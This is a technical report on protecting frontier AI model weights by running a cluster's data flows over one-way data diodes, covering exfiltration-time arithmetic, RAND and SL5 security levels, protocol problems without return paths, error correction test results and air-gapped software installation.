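# Which data flows of a frontier AI cluster can run over strictly one-way links

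## What is one-way transfer, and what crosses an AI cluster's boundary?

A data diode is a network link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, and no second fiber runs back. An operator worried about theft can place a diode at the edge of a network, pointing inward. Data can then enter, but neither a careless employee nor an intruder with full control of the machines inside can send anything out over that link. A firewall gives a weaker guarantee because it blocks traffic with software rules, which an attacker who takes over the firewall can rewrite.

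Usage of the term "data diode" varies a little. The *Data Diode* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers any device that lets data travel only one way, and gives "unidirectional gateway" as a synonym. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes a more elaborate system that combines one-way hardware with software that copies databases and imitates the servers and devices ordinary programs communicate with. The software is useful because many network protocols stall when no acknowledgment comes back.

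### Why anyone would want one around an AI model

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A company trains such a model on a training cluster, which is thousands of specialized chips (accelerators) joined into one machine by a fast internal network. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file and has suitable chips can run the model.

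*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), explains why thieves would want that file, drawing on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. The weights are the product of training data, refinements of method, and computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs none of these, only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing to run it, which costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

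The other reason to concentrate on weights is their size. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not a terabyte of numbers, and RAND points out that most work with a model does not require anyone to read the whole file freely. A very large secret is comparatively easy to protect when little data can leave, and easier still when none can. This makes an inbound-only boundary attractive, because it lets data enter over a network but never leave over one. The natural place for this boundary is around the enclave, the isolated part of a cluster in which systems can read the weights.

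Such a boundary would close the network route, which is how a distant attacker could take terabytes at once. It would not stop every theft, because someone could still walk out with a disk, and RAND lists experiments in which researchers extracted data from unconnected computers through radio emissions and an internal speaker.

### Three ways to point a diode

A diode pointing into the enclave lets data in but not out. It protects the confidentiality of data inside the enclave but not the integrity of what arrives, so poisoned training data or sabotaged software passes through as easily as legitimate files. Senders outside also can't confirm over the link that their data arrived.

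An outward diode has the opposite properties. No outsider can send a command or a malicious file through it, so it shields the machines behind it from interference. But an intruder already inside can send the weights out at the link's full speed. At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND suggests using an outward diode to send monitoring logs to a separate network with no other connections, so that an intruder on the monitored machines cannot go back and edit the record. The danger of an outward diode depends heavily on where it leads. Data that leaks through the logging diode ends up in another isolated network, which is much better than the internet.

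Two diodes, one pointing in and one pointing out, make a two-way link. Together they can carry commands in and results out, and also the weights, if someone arranges it. An operator still gains something over a plain cable, because the inbound link can be fast while the outbound link is slow and inspected. The secrecy of the weights then depends on the outbound link's low speed and inspection rather than on the diodes.

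### The traffic of an AI data center

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes what such a boundary would have to cut through. The document, NIST SP 800-239, is still an initial public draft, published on July 27, 2026, with comments due by September 25. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling to separate work.

They divide an AI data center into four functional zones. The computing zone prepares data, trains models and runs them. The data storage zone holds datasets and supplies them fast enough for training. The access zone handles connections from outside and checks the identity of users and administrators. It contains an AI gateway, which receives requests to the model and returns responses, and a data transfer node, which moves large volumes of data between external and internal storage. The management zone handles configuration,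 monitoring and logging. A separate network connects it to each server's baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and inspect the server even when its operating system has failed.

Guo and Tomlinson group machines by function, and an enclave boundary would cut across those groups. At least the parts of the computing zone that handle the weights have to be inside the enclave, along with any storage that holds them. The access zone has to straddle the boundary because it connects the two sides. The management zone also straddles it wherever administrators or suppliers work remotely. In their draft, they write that some high-security centers can rate-limit the gateways through which data enters and leaves, but they give no figure.

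Ten kinds of traffic cover most of what a frontier developer would need to move across the cluster's boundary. The zones in the last column are inferred from the descriptions in the NIST draft.

| Flow | What moves | Direction of the useful data | Main zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and updates | Text and other datasets, software, patches | In | Access, storage |
| Telemetry | Automatic readings of machines: temperatures, error counts, logs | Out | Management |
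| Model outputs | Requests in, responses out | Both | Access |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of a model, on their way to a backup or serving site | Out | Storage |
| Researcher sessions | Keystrokes and commands in, screens and results out | Both | Access |
| Vendor support | Diagnostic files out, advice and fixes in | Both | Management |
| Incident response | Evidence out, instructions and tools in | Both | Management |
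| Human feedback and agent training | Model attempts out, ratings or the responses of outside tools in | Both | Access, computing |
| Multi-site synchronization | Updates to the weights, between clusters training one model | Both | Computing |
| Cloud control | Commands in, status and billing records out | Both | Management |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, often with the extra values the training program needs to resume. In agent training, a model attempts a task by taking actions, and the developer uses the recorded attempt, called a rollout, to improve the model. Cloud control, or the control plane, is the set of systems a cloud company uses to create, configure, monitor and bill for its customers' machines.

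Only the flow in the first row runs purely inward. Two run outward and the other seven go both ways, so replacing every cable with an inward diode would make the cluster very safe but unusable. Some of the two-way traffic is essential to the work and some is a habit of design, and telling them apart requires a closer look at each flow.

### Four tests for each flow

1. Which way does the payload move? The payload is the data that somebody actually wants at the other end, as distinct from the greetings, receipts and error messages around it.
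2. Does the sender need an answer? Any channel by which the receiving side can reply counts as a return path, even if it carries a single acknowledgment.
3. How does the outward volume compare with the size of the weights?
4. Can the other end of the exchange move inside the boundary?

The first two tests give different results more often than one might expect. A file transfer into the enclave passes the first test because its payload moves inward, but the usual software fails the second because it continually sends small confirmations outward and halts without them. An engineer can sometimes fix this by changing the software, for instance by having the sender repeat everything several times in the hope that one copy of each piece gets through. No software change will help when the purpose of the exchange is to get an answer, as when someone asks a model a question.

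The third test applies to traffic that has to leave the enclave and compares its size with that of the weights. If a flow normally sends out a few megabytes a day and the weights take up terabytes, the operator can install an outbound cap, a hardware limit on how many bits per second may leave the enclave. The cap can be high enough for the flow but far too low for anyone to steal the weights quickly. This doesn't work for a bulk outbound flow, one as large as the weights or larger, because any cap that lets the flow out promptly would also let a stolen copy of the weights out promptly. A checkpoint is the extreme case, since it contains the weights.

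Relocation, the subject of the fourth test, removes a crossing by moving the far end of the flow inside the boundary. For example, machines commonly set their clocks by querying a time server and measuring how long the reply takes, which requires traffic both ways even though the payload only comes in. Installing a reference clock inside the boundary means that traffic no longer has to cross it. Other relocations cost far more, because the far end may be a team of people, another company's product or a second data center. Each relocation also adds equipment, and perhaps staff, to the area the operator is trying to keep small.

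### How long a copy takes to leave

The third test needs a measure, and the natural one is weight-transfer time, the time that an outward channel would need to carry a full copy of the weights:

T = 8 × N × b / R

T is the time in seconds, N is the number of parameters (individual weights), b is the number of bytes that store each one, and R is the channel's rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. If several channels lead out, R is the sum of their rates. If the cluster has an inbound diode and no channel leading out, R is zero and the transfer can never finish.

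A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. That size is plausible, since RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up 1 TB or more and that it expected them to grow. A channel of 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, would carry a full copy in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 185 days.

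The same formula also gives the maximum outward bandwidth for a chosen copying time. If an operator wants a full copy to take ten years, all outward channels combined must carry no more than about 51 kilobits per second (also calculated here), roughly the speed of a home telephone modem in the late 1990s.

However, a thief may not need the full copy. Models often work acceptably with each weight rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of the size assumed here. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a portion of the weights, say 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting a limit. That reduces the illustrative model to 200 gigabytes (GB), which could be sent out at 1 megabit per second in under 19 days. The ten-year cap falls to about 5 kilobits per second.

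### From RAND's security levels to the SL5 draft

RAND defined its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. SL3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. All three levels include limits on output.

At SL3, the limit is one of several options for researchers who need to run their own code against the weights. In one example, a server has an input-only interface for code and data and a second interface that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) per hour. RAND equates this to about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND appears to have confused bits with bytes. At SL4, the limit applies generally, and hardware must enforce it. All network connections out of the protected installation together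 may carry only a set share of the weights each year. RAND gives 5 percent as an example and notes that the threshold needs more research. Traffic still goes both ways at this level, through simple special-purpose hardware that accepts little besides requests to the model.

SL5 allows two ways to store weights. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expected to house training and at least part of research. Removing information from this network should be rare and require several people's approval, and no more than 50GB a month may leave in total, including on disks and paper. The second is a new kind of tamperproof module that runs the model and cannot output its weights. RAND expected customer-facing services to use such modules, but knew of none that existed.

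The table applies these limits to the illustrative model. Its rates and times are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Outward limit | Steady rate | Time for all 2TB | Time for 200GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 19 days |
| RAND SL5 example: 50GB a month | 152 kbit/s | 40 months | 4 months |
| RAND SL4 example: 5% of the weights a year | 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 2 years |
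| RAND SL3 example: 400KB an hour | 0.9 kbit/s | 570 years | 57 years |

For this model, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit, even though SL5 is the higher security level. Fifty gigabytes a month adds up to 30 percent of the model in a year, and would match the 5 percent rule only for a 12TB model. The two limits do not conflict, because SL5 includes every SL4 measure and the tighter limit would still apply to a network connection. But a fixed monthly allowance protects a small model much less than a large one, and an operator who adopted the 50GB figure without calculating what share of the model it represents could badly overestimate the protection it gives.

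The specialists RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming legitimate use. Part of the dispute depends on how much data legitimate work has to send out, which varies so much between flows that there may be no general answer.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from several AI companies, began work in March 2025 and aims to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out the Task Force's first requirements. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as construction and chip design.

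The design has two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds what Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network, where a company develops, trains and internally uses its models. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network, though it may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Data from outside first enters a physically separate staging area and moves on only after screening for malicious content. The draft doesn't name a particular device for that transfer. On a plain reading, the ban on external connections would exclude even a diode that only lets data in from the internet, which would make the outer boundary stricter than an inbound-only one.

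This picture does not include customers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for work inside the company than for sale to the public. A company that wanted to sell access to a protected model would need something their draft does not describe.

The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, each within a single facility. They hold every system that reads the protected weights directly, whether to train, run or fine-tune a model or to study its inner workings. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may develop code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs itself run outside the enclave, in confined environments on the wider network.

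The inner boundary is looser than a diode, since code and requests go in and responses come out. Thiergart and colleagues keep this two-way link narrow and put a hardware cap on its outbound traffic. The cap is meant to hold even if an attacker defeats every other defense undetected. They state that it assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they call for other controls where that assumption fails. To stay under the limit, they suggest moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave (relocation) or shrinking what goes out, for instance by summarizing results first or removing the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

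The draft sets no number for the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list it among their open questions and say it should depend on the model's size and the attackers a company expects. Until someone sets the number, nobody can say which outward flows would fit through the link. A cap of 1 megabit per second would allow 10.8 GB a day, enough to copy out the illustrative model in half a year. RAND's 5 percent rule would lengthen that to 20 years and leave about 270 MB a day for everything else that has to go out (both calculated for this report).

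## What stops working when the receiver cannot answer?

Ordinary file-transfer software halts when sending through an inward diode because the confirmations it waits for cannot get out. These confirmations serve several purposes, and a one-way design needs a substitute for each.

### TCP

Most file transfers and remote logins run on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which splits data into packets and delivers it to the receiving program complete and in order. Under the current standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, every stage of a connection depends on replies.

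A TCP connection opens with a three-way handshake. The sender transmits the number from which it will count its bytes, the receiver confirms it and sends its own starting number, and the sender confirms that. On an inward diode, the first message arrives but the receiver's reply cannot leave. The sender repeats its first message for at least three minutes, then gives up without delivering any of the file. If a machine inside the enclave tries to open the connection, the diode blocks its first message.

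A TCP sender modified to skip the handshake would still stall without acknowledgments. To recover from losses, TCP keeps a copy of everything it sends until the receiver acknowledges it, and resends whatever isn't acknowledged in time. With no acknowledgments, the sender would repeat the same first bytes and then close the connection, after at least 100 seconds under the recommended settings. Flow control would also limit how much it could send. Each acknowledgment carries the receive window, the number of bytes the receiver has room for, and the sender may not run further ahead than that. Unless both ends have agreed on an extension, the window cannot exceed 65,535 bytes, so the sender would get through at most the first 64 kilobytes of a 10 TB dataset.

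Even if only acknowledgments are allowed out, an intruder who controlled the receiving machine could fill them with stolen data. Eddy recommends acknowledging at least every second full-sized packet, which makes about 3.4 billion acknowledgments for 10 TB sent in standard 1,500-byte packets. At 40 bytes each, they total roughly 137 GB of outward traffic (both figures are calculated), more than two thirds the size of the 200 GB compact copy of the illustrative model.

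Network layers below TCP can also need a signal from the other end. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe a diode they built from two fiber converters and an optical splitter for about $70. The sending converter could not establish a link without incoming light, so they used the splitter to feed its own light back to it. The sending computer also needed the receiver's hardware address, which it would normally request over the network, so they entered it by hand.

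### Agreeing on an encryption key

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the usual way to encrypt a connection and check who is at the other end. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version. A full opening exchange takes one round trip, as it has since the first edition of that standard (Rescorla, 2018).

To start a TLS connection, the client creates a temporary pair of keys, one secret and one public, and sends the public one. The server replies with its own temporary public key and a certificate that establishes its identity. Each side combines its secret key with the other side's public key to compute the same encryption key. A client outside an inward diode never receives the server's reply, so it cannot compute the encryption key or check the certificate. A client that has connected before can send data immediately under a saved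 key, but the earlier connection needed a reply. TLS also normally runs on top of TCP, which itself needs replies.

Over a one-way link, the sender can instead encrypt to a key it already has. Staff generate a long-term key pair for the receiver and carry the public key to the sender once, by hand. For each transfer, the sender then derives a fresh encryption key that only the holder of the matching secret key can recover. *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues) describes a general scheme of this kind, with optional variants in which the sender also proves its identity. A draft of the same title (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) would replace it and, of those variants, keep only the one that relies on a secret shared in advance. A sender without such a secret would have to sign its files separately.

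If the receiver uses a fixed key, someone who later steals it can decrypt old recordings. TLS prevents this, even if a server's long-term key is stolen, by discarding the temporary keys it used for each session. The receiver also can't check that a message is new by sending a fresh challenge, so it needs a counter or timestamp to reject old transfers that an attacker resends.

Pukšta's master's thesis, *Transferring data into a partially isolated system* (2025), combined these pieces in a working protocol for sending files and commands to machines that analyze malware. The protocol identifies both ends by their public keys and rejects replayed sessions. It requires the operator to know the link's speed and loss rate beforehand. Pukšta's receiving program could not keep up with the sender and sometimes crashed.

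### Services that machines take for granted

A cluster also depends on small services that its machines use constantly. With nearly all of them, a machine sends a request and waits for a reply. If the server is outside a diode that only lets data into the cluster, the request cannot reach it.

| Service | Ordinary use | What works behind an inward diode |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup (DNS) | A machine asks a server for the address that belongs to a name | Run a server locally and send the list of names inward on a schedule |
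| Clock synchronization (NTP) | A machine queries a time server and measures the delay of the reply | Broadcast the time inward, or keep a reference clock inside |
| Directory login | A machine asks a central server to check a password and a user's permissions | Run the directory locally; account changes can come in |
| Certificate revocation | A machine asks the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, or downloads a list of canceled ones | Broadcast the signed list inward; the live query has no one-way form |
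| License servers | A program asks for permission to run | Run the server locally if the seller allows it; a check with the seller's own server has no one-way form |
| Network file systems | Each read or write is a request to a file server | No one-way form; copy the files in and serve them locally |

Time is the easiest data to broadcast. A machine that receives a time signal without measuring the round trip has to assume a delay, and its clock will be off by any error in that assumption. Light takes half a microsecond to travel through 100 meters of fiber, so on a short data diode most of the error would come from the computers at either end.

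A certificate revocation list carries a date by which the next one is due. If the link fails, once that date passes, machines inside must either reject every certificate the list covers or continue to trust some that the issuer may have canceled. An operator can avoid this for internal traffic by issuing and canceling its own certificates inside the enclave. Directory login has a similar weakness, since a lost update could leave a dismissed employee's account active. Sending the complete list each time is safer than sending only the changes, because each complete list that arrives repairs any earlier loss.

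Across a one-way link, no machine inside can open a file on a server outside, because opening it requires a request. Product listings can mislead on this point. OPSWAT, a vendor, lists NTP forwarding and Windows file sharing among the protocols its one-way gateways support. For file sharing, this can only mean that the gateway copies files from a share on one side to a share on the other.

Package downloads, monitoring by polling, and remote attestation (in which a machine proves to a distant party what software it runs) also begin with a request.

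### Replacing the conversation with two proxies

The standard solution for file transfers is to put a proxy computer on each side of the diode to stand in for the distant machine.

1. The program outside opens an ordinary TCP connection, with TLS if required, to the sending proxy on its own side of the diode. The proxy answers every message, so the program needs no modification.
2. The sending proxy cuts the data into blocks and the blocks into numbered packets. For each block it computes some repair packets, and for the whole file it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
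3. The proxy transmits the packets at a controlled rate using the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which has no handshake and no acknowledgments.
4. The receiving proxy sorts the packets by number, uses the repair packets to reconstruct missing ones, and compares its own hash of the result with the sender's.
5. If the hashes match, the receiving proxy opens a second TCP connection to the destination inside or writes the file to a disk there.

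Safeguards for links where the receiver cannot answer are common, though not every product includes all of them. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes a commercial diode that converts data into sequenced UDP packets and rebuilds it on the far side. *Welcome to Lidi's documentation!*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, introduces lidi, the agency's tool for copying files or TCP streams across a one-way link.

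With proxies, a success message from the program outside means only that the sending proxy has a copy of the file. TLS also ends at the sending proxy, so the proxy can read and alter the file unless the original sender encrypted and signed it first.

A hostile sender can transmit anything to the receiving proxy, including packets that exploit bugs in the software that reads them. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) require the receiver to verify a signature before it processes any payload, and they deliver encryption keys over a separate optical channel. Their design depends on whoever holds the signing key, and they accept that a compromised sender would defeat it. They have filed a provisional patent application on parts of the design.

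### Ten terabytes and 12.5 missing packets

The repair packets in step 2 are a form of forward error correction, in which the sender transmits extra information in advance because the receiver can't request it later. The simplest version works like the total of a column of numbers. If one number is missing, subtracting the others from the total recovers it. More complex codes produce many repair packets for a block, and each can replace roughly one missing packet, whichever one it is.

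In a hypothetical transfer, a 10 TB dataset travels as 1.25 billion packets of 8,000 bytes over a link that loses one packet in 100 million. On average, 12.5 packets go missing. If losses are independent, the chance of losing none is e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000, so an unprotected transfer almost never arrives whole.

Adding one repair packet to every group of 1,000 increases traffic by 10 GB, or 0.1%. A group then fails only if it loses at least two packets, and the chance that this happens to any of the 1.25 million groups is about 1 in 16,000. With two repair packets per group, the chance of failure falls to about 1 in 5 billion. Sending the entire dataset twice adds 10 TB, 500 times as much traffic as two repair packets per group, and has a higher chance of failure, about 1 in 8 million.

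These results change if losses come in bursts. If the link loses the same number of packets on average, but always 50 in a row, a transfer averages a quarter of a burst, and an unprotected transfer arrives whole 78 percent of the time. But one or two repair packets per group no longer help, because a burst removes at least 25 packets from some group.

| Protection | Extra data | Chance of failure, scattered losses | Chance of failure, bursts of 50 |
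|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Over 99.999% | 22% |
| 1 repair packet per 1,000 | 10 GB | 1 in 16,000 | 22% |
| 2 repair packets per 1,000 | 20 GB | 1 in 5 billion | 22% |
| 2 per 1,000, with 100 groups interleaved | 20 GB | 1 in 5 billion | Under 1 in a billion |
| Everything twice, copies far apart | 10 TB | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 200 million |

Interleaving means sending one packet from each of 100 groups in turn, so consecutive packets belong to different groups. A burst that destroys 50 consecutive packets then removes at most one from any group, and two repair packets per group can handle a burst of up to 200. The receiver needs about 800 MB of memory to hold 100 unfinished groups at a time. Repeated packets also need to be spaced apart, because one burst will destroy both copies if the sender transmits them back to back.

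### Loss and speed in practice

Real losses do come in bursts. Story and den Besten sent one gigabit (125 MB) of random data through their diode 10,000 times under each of many software settings. On Linux, 99.99 percent of lost packets reached the receiving computer but were dropped because the program was reading too slowly and the receive buffer was full. The other losses occurred at a rate of about one packet in 50 million, twice the rate in the example above. Each affected transfer lost between one and 109 packets this way, usually close together.

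Even two computers joined by a short fiber can lose packets when the receiver's buffer fills up. By default, Linux gives a program a 213-kilobyte buffer, which a full gigabit link fills in 1.7 milliseconds (arithmetic), so even a very short pause in the program is enough to lose packets. When Story and den Besten enlarged the buffer to 8.4 MB, no setting they tried on Linux failed more than once in 10,000 transfers. Saving data in a separate thread also helped, because the program could keep reading from the network.

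Slowing the sender is another remedy, and it usually helps. Lidi's *Performance and fiability parameters*, which documents a separate version of lidi, advises operators to measure the link's maximum bandwidth and then set a limit. But transfers can also fail more often at a lower rate. When Story and den Besten's test program used a single thread for reading and saving, only 33 percent of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.6 percent at full speed. Operators therefore have to test rate limits on the actual machines.

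Their Linux results for four programs show how much protection matters. The last column is arithmetic.

| Program and protection | Complete transfers | Average time per gigabit | 10 TB at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, none | 93.89% | 1.07 s | 24 hours |
| UDPcast, none | 78.79% | 1.61 s | 36 hours |
| UDPcast, 25% repair packets, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s | 88 hours |
| lidi, 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s | 25 hours |
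| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s | 36 hours |
| pydiode, everything twice | 100% | 2.35 s | 52 hours |

Netcat's time leaves out a fixed one-second wait at the end of each transfer. Pydiode, which Story and den Besten wrote, sends data in chunks of 100 packets and repeats each chunk once, so the two copies of each packet are 100 packets apart.

Lidi needs 50 percent repair data, compared with 0.2 percent in the worked example, because of the size of its loss bursts. A standard lidi block fills about 500 packets, so 2 percent repair data can replace about ten. Among transfers that overflowed the buffer at that setting, the median loss was 57 packets in those that failed and 2.5 in those that succeeded. With a faster receiving program, lidi would probably need a much smaller share of repair data, and Story and den Besten recommend preventing losses before trying to correct them.

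The 100 percent results are also less reassuring for large datasets. The test of each setting consisted of 10,000 one-gigabit transfers, or 1.25 TB in total, which is an eighth of a 10 TB dataset. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could easily have produced no failures in that test, yet it would spoil on average eight of the dataset's 80,000 one-gigabit pieces. It therefore makes sense to split a dataset into many files, each with its own hash, so that one failure doesn't ruin the rest.

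Commercial diodes are much faster, according to their sellers. Thales' *elips secure diode* specifies up to 25 gigabits per second, at which 10 TB would take 53 minutes. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* claims up to 100 gigabits per second, or 13 minutes, with no loss within the rated bandwidth. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors don't publish data on reliability. The price of a commercial diode, which can exceed $100,000, is unlikely to matter much to an AI company. Speed might, but even the $70 diode was fast enough to bring in 10 TB over a long weekend.

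### Finding out that a transfer failed

The receiver can detect a damaged file by checking its hash, but it cannot tell the sender. Pydiode sends the hash in a series of identical closing packets so that it is unlikely to get lost. The check matters even with error correction because, according to the lidi documentation, the decoder can produce a wrong block without detecting the error if too many packets arrive corrupted.

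The sender still gets no report of the error. Someone inside can read the error log and telephone a colleague outside. The call is technically a return path, though a very narrow one, since it takes only 17 bits to identify one failed file out of 80,000. Cogent DataHub describes a manual procedure for its industrial data software in which a user sets the sender's buffer back to a time before the loss and resends everything from that point, including data that had already arrived. No report from inside is needed if the sender repeats the whole dataset on a schedule and the receiver keeps only the files it lacks.

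Hash checks miss some failures because nothing arrives to compare. When a lidi transfer failed in Story and den Besten's tests, the receiving program never finished, and they had to stop it after 60 seconds. One UDPcast receiver waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the packet that announced the transfer. If each file had a sequence number, the receiver could detect a missing file once the next one arrived. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, advises agencies to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, mainly because a sudden change may indicate malicious activity. A drop to zero would also reveal a broken link. If the sender is often idle, it can transmit a short message every few seconds, and the receiver can raise an alarm when the messages stop.

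## Can training data, code and updates come in one way?

Training data, code and updates can mostly come in one way, because the payload only moves inward and nearly all of it can wait. A training run lasts weeks or months, so a dataset that arrives a day late does little harm, and repair packets can replace lost data. The exceptions are exchanges in which something inside the enclave has to request the next item. Some of what arrives may also be malicious, a problem that no link can solve.

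### How long a training set takes to arrive

Text training data needs about four bytes per token, since an English token averages about four characters and a four-byte number can also identify any token in a model's vocabulary. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens occupy 60 TB, which a diode running at 10 gigabits per second would bring in within about 13 hours. Images and video are far larger, and a petabyte of them (1,000 TB) would take a little over nine days.

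Published training set sizes are of this order. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for another family of open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion. At the small end, *Think Twice* (2026) describes a pair of models trained on 805 billion. The sizes and times in the table are calculated at four bytes per token and the link's full speed.

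| Training set | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6, 805 billion tokens | 3.2 TB | 43 minutes |
| Worked example, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 13 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 15.6 trillion tokens | 62 TB | 14 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion tokens | 132 TB | 29 hours |
| Images and video | 1 PB | 9.3 days |

These comparisons have limits. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. For the 27 that offered open weights but little else, developers disclosed the size of the training data in 23 cases and how they acquired it in only five. The audit did not cover models whose weights stay private, which are the ones an enclave would protect. A token count also leaves out data the developer collected but discarded. If the developer filters inside the enclave and discards nine tenths of the raw text, the transfer grows from 60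 TB to 600 TB and takes five and a half days. Filtering outside the enclave keeps it at 60 TB.

The link would be idle most of the time. A run that reads 60 TB over 90 days uses about 62 megabits per second on average, well under a hundredth of the link's capacity. A petabyte over the same period needs about 1 gigabit per second. Training can begin as soon as the first part of the dataset arrives.

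The 60 TB is 30 times the size of the illustrative model, but a larger volume of incoming data doesn't help a thief, so the operator can make the inward link as fast as the budget allows.

Some datasets already come in pieces that suit a one-way link. The corpus in *Think Twice* consists of 806 files, or shards, each with a hash that records its origin. A shard holds about a billion tokens, or 4 GB at four bytes per token, and would cross the diode in about three seconds.

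### One software release, from download to installation

Software is much smaller than training data, but a program that lacks one component may not install, while a dataset that lacks a few documents is still usable. Most programs rely on dozens or hundreds of packages written by other people, and installers normally download these during installation.

NVIDIA's instructions for installing its GPU Operator, which sets up drivers across a cluster, show how deep the habit runs. By default the installer fetches container images (programs bundled with the files they need), and the driver container then downloads several operating-system packages of its own. Neither step works behind an inward diode. The operator has to bring in everything beforehand:

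1. Staff outside install the release on a connected test machine that matches those in the enclave, and record the exact version of every package it downloads.
2. They copy all the packages and container images into a bundle, which will serve as a local mirror of the public sources.
3. They compute a hash for each file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest with a secret key.
4. The sending proxy transmits the bundle across the diode to a separate staging area.
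5. Scanners in the staging area look for malicious content and hold back anything suspicious.
6. A machine inside recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with a public key it already has, so it doesn't need to contact the signer.
7. The cluster installs the release from a local server.

These methods are fairly standard. AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* follows the same pattern for its own accelerators, in which staff download the software on a connected system, transfer it, and install it from an internal registry, a server that stores container images. In NVIDIA's *NMC Launchpad (air-gapped)*, a redirect sends every image request to the local registry, so staff don't have to edit each image's address. Software signing is also routine, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced guidance on extending it to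 machine-learning files.

An operator could also put the staging area on the outer side of the diode. The scanners could then report rejected files to the sender over a two-way network, with no return path from the enclave, but attackers could also reach the scanners over that network. A compromised scanner could let a bad file through, but any change it made to a good file would be detected, because the sender signs the bundle before it reaches the scanners.

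### When a package is missing

If the bundle lacks a package, an installer behind an inward diode cannot download it, because the request cannot get out. The installer times out and the build stops. On an ordinary network, the installer would download the package in seconds and nobody would notice the omission.

NVIDIA's driver container needs kernel headers, files that define how it interfaces with the core of the operating system, and it could not fetch them in disconnected installations. Merla's fix, described in *Allow custom repo configuration for driver container in air-gapped installations*, lets users point the container to their own package repository. The repository must still hold headers for the exact kernel version in use, so an operating-system update inside the enclave can break a driver installation that previously worked.

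When a package is missing, as when a file is damaged, someone inside has to send a message out. Here the message is the package's name and version, perhaps 50 characters in all. A colleague outside finds the package and includes it and its dependencies in the next transfer. With one transfer a day, a build that fails on three packages one after another is delayed by three days.

Operators can make this rare by mirroring whole repositories rather than only the packages they know they need, since inward bandwidth is cheap. NVIDIA's *Proxy & Air-Gapped Environments* instructs users to build a local mirror for their version of the operating system. Staff can also rehearse every installation outside, on a replica of the enclave's machines with the network cable unplugged. The replica can be almost exact because every program in the enclave came in through the same link. It stops matching only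 when someone inside removes or reconfigures something without telling the staff outside.

Mirroring tools can also omit images that never arrived. Red Hat's *Mirroring images for a disconnected installation by using the oc-mirror plugin v2* describes a tool that keeps archives small by including only new images. By default, these are images new since the previous run, according to the command reference, *oc mirror*. If the previous archive didn't cross the diode, the next one will lack its contents, and the sender won't know. A "since" option works around this by including everything new since a chosen date. An operator who sends an archive every week, each covering the past four weeks, loses an image only if four transfers in a row fail.

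### Patches, firmware and threat feeds

Security patches can't wait as long as other updates. Guo and Tomlinson note that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018. They omit the unit but presumably mean days.

The diode adds almost no delay, since a 20 GB bundle of patches crosses in 16 seconds. But with weekly transfers and three days of screening and testing, a patch would reach the machines about six and a half days after release on average, and ten days at worst.

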